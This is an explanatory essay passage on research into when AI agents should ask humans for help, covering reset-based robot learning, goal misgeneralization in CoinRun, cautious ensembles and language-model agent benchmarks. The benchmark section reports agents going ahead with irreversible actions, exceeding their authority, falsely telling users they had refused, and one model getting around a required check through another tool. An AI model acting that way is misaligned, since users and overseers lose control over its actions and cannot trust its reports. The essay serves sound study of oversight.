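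A person supplies the labels at each reset. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by binary search. For 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels. In a maze with trenches, the method needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, whereas two earlier safety methods used a label for every state.

The robots needed 80 resets for putting a mug in its place and 124 for inserting a peg into a hole, roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The robots also asked for resets less often as training went on, which looks like the self-sufficiency in the theorems.

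But these robots asked for help after getting stuck, and the classifier needed examples of irreversible states before it could recognize them. In the maze, moving randomly after the classifier judged the robot stuck even improved learning, because it produced more varied examples of these states. A surgical robot cannot be trained this way if collecting examples means letting patients die. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the robot may then go a long time without asking for help.

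### Asking after passing the coin

A detector that needs no examples of disaster could use the agent's own uncertainty. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game where the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, and the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

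The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels. The first agent asked for help when its probabilities for the possible actions indicated uncertainty. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and the agent collected more coins with each of them than it did without help. However, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

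The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector trained to map familiar inputs close to a central point, so that an input's distance from that point indicates how unfamiliar it is. This worked better, especially when the detector was given the agent's internal representation of the image. But an agent that asked at random did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions help because some come early, before the agent has made its mistake.

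The researchers trained two rules directly on the test levels to find out what a good rule would look like. With a rule based on the image, the agent asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. With a rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4 percent) than when it was present (6.1 percent). Training had produced a rule that made the agent ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. A level with a coin in the middle may therefore be very close, in that representation, to one without it.

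Uncertainty can be a good signal of when to ask in other tasks. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Two rules for deciding when to ask an expert cut the average number of queries from 200 to around 18, with nearly the same failure rate as asking constantly.

### No method that works everywhere

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, a novice agent either acted itself or let an expert act. The score was the reward minus a penalty for the expert's help, averaged over several penalty levels. Benjamin Plaut, the lead researcher on the theorems, contributed to both this study and the CoinRun study.

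The novice had no access to the expert or the test tasks during training, so the researchers needed another way to decide when it should ask. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the novice and had the normal novice act as its expert. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. No single method was best in more than three, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Rules based on the novice's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun.

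In 10 environments, a rule for when to ask that was trained on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better than the best practical method. In 15 environments, such rules worked better when given direct observations of the environment than when given only the novice's internal representation or its action probabilities. But an agent would need to practise on the test tasks to learn such a rule, and it cannot do so safely if mistakes are permanent. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak copy, so their results may be somewhat too favourable.

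### Planning for the worst of several guesses

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained agents to name handwritten digits for a reward of 1 per correct answer. An eleventh action, which the researchers call asking for help, always gave a reward of 0.25. They then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters, for which no digit was the right answer. An ordinary agent asked for help on under 2 percent of the clothing pictures, because it nearly always expected a higher reward from naming at least one of the digits.

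The cautious agent used many neural networks, each trained separately to predict rewards. The networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for the help action, but their predictions for the other actions differed on unfamiliar pictures. In its most cautious setting, the agent repeatedly sampled 20 of these networks and improved its policy according to the one that gave it the lowest value.

When it planned for one picture at a time, this agent asked for help on 89 percent of clothing pictures, 68 percent of letters and less than 2 percent of familiar digits. Many of the letters it missed, such as "o" and "s", resemble digits. When a single policy had to cover all the pictures in a set, the agent asked for help on only 29 percent of the clothing and 6 percent of the letters.

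The same method made a simulated car drive more slowly when obstacles appeared on the road for the first time. In training, the car had met obstacles only beside the road. Some networks predicted that hitting one on the road would be just as bad, and the cautious agent acted on those predictions.

Agents also have to learn this kind of caution. When the researchers added some noise to the rewards and trained on only 1 percent of the digits, the networks did not learn that asking for help reliably gave a small reward, so planning for the worst case no longer made the agent ask. The agent with the least knowledge therefore did not ask most often. The 2026 algorithm, by contrast, always asks at the first step because its list is empty.

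### Language-model agents that act first

Many agents now use language models to operate software, and some of their actions are irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by one change, such as a missing necessary tool or added conflicting evidence. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

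The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7 percent. Models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1 percent of those where they should hold back. They were no better at holding back when the task involved changing something than when it only involved reporting information. The tested models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest. Within the Claude and Gemini families, newer models were better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

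In 17.8 percent of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but also failed to explain the problem or ask about it. In another 19.7 percent it simply went ahead. In 2.6 percent it went ahead and then told the user that it had refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Better detection alone might not have prevented these failures. On some tasks, the problem became apparent only while the agent was using its tools. In 74 percent of the failures on those tasks, a tool had returned the relevant information before the agent went ahead, though this does not prove that the model recognized the problem.

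*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared models' choices when judging an action with their behavior when carrying out the task. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and could choose to ask the user for permission. They then received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to complete with tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when it acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5 percent of the time when judging and 4.2 percent when acting.

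The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. In the second test, for example, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. How often the models should have asked is also debatable. Three computer-science students labelled the full set of 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. In the theorems, the mentor's policy determines what is right, but people who use software agents may disagree about when they want to be asked.

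An answer may also fail to settle the matter, although in the theorems it always does. Pochampally answered each model's question with a fixed approval. The model then carried out the action in 97.5 percent of cases where it had simply asked for permission, but a plain "yes" was enough in only a third of cases where it had asked about timing.

### Written rules and learned rules

These results support an objection to applying the theorems to trained systems, which is that an agent must be disposed to ask as well as able to recognize an unfamiliar situation. The 2026 algorithm avoids this problem because its asking rule is part of the program and the learner cannot override it. In a trained language model, asking is one of many possible outputs, and training determines how likely it is.

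*AgentAsk* (2025) shows how developers can train a rule for when AI agents should ask each other, rather than people, for clarification. A controller first learns from examples of when, whom and what to ask. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, then adjusts the rule while limiting delay and cost.

Penalising an agent for asking makes sense for everyday questions but can also stop it from asking rare, important ones. Suppose training deducts 1 point for a question and 1,000 points for a disaster, and a certain action causes a disaster once in 10,000 times. Taking that action without asking loses only 0.1 points on average, so training favours acting without asking. A larger penalty for disasters could change this, but the agent never experiences that penalty if no disaster happens during training.

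Developers can instead write the rule into the model's instructions. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies about when to ask, and the models chose correctly between acting and asking in at least 97 percent of cases. Their six errors were all unnecessary questions. The models can therefore follow an asking rule, at least in short artificial cases. But a rule such as "ask before deleting a file permanently" works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. "Ask when the situation is unfamiliar" covers more, but it depends on the model detecting unfamiliarity, which was the original problem.

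A third option is to enforce the rule outside the model, as Althoubi's command checks do. This is closest to the theorems, because a separate program decides whether the proposed action goes ahead, even if the model would not ask on its own. In a familiar state, a wrong proposal causes a loss of at most L × ε, whether it results from ignorance or from a badly learned goal. The total loss still depends on how many wrong proposals the model makes, and the program needs a reliable measure of distance.

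The program must also control every route by which the model can act. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using another tool. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that leave the decision to the model. An external rule that the model cannot bypass answers part of it.

### When people intervene less often

The rate of human intervention can fall because an agent has learned, but also because its detector has become less sensitive, its designers have raised the penalty for asking, or its users now give it easier work. If people step in on their own initiative, the rate also depends on whether they are still paying attention.

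An agent that makes few requests for help is not necessarily competent. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, one comparison method used only 10 resets in total, far fewer than their own method, but it had no rule for requesting help when stuck and made no meaningful progress on the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked few questions in Pochampally's second test, though the same model had often chosen to ask when it judged the same scenarios. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a 2026 test of four models, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs. Agents that asked the user first exceeded it less often.

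To tell whether an agent has learned or has only stopped asking, someone has to check steps at which it did not ask. The random queries in the 2026 algorithm, which train the learner, could also provide this check. In familiar states, the share of these queries where the mentor's answer differs from the agent's action estimates how often the agent acts differently from the mentor when it acts alone.

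Such checks catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If a surgeon checks 1,000 randomly chosen steps and agrees with the robot every time, the true rate of disagreement could still be 0.3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, she would need to check about 300,000 steps without a disagreement.
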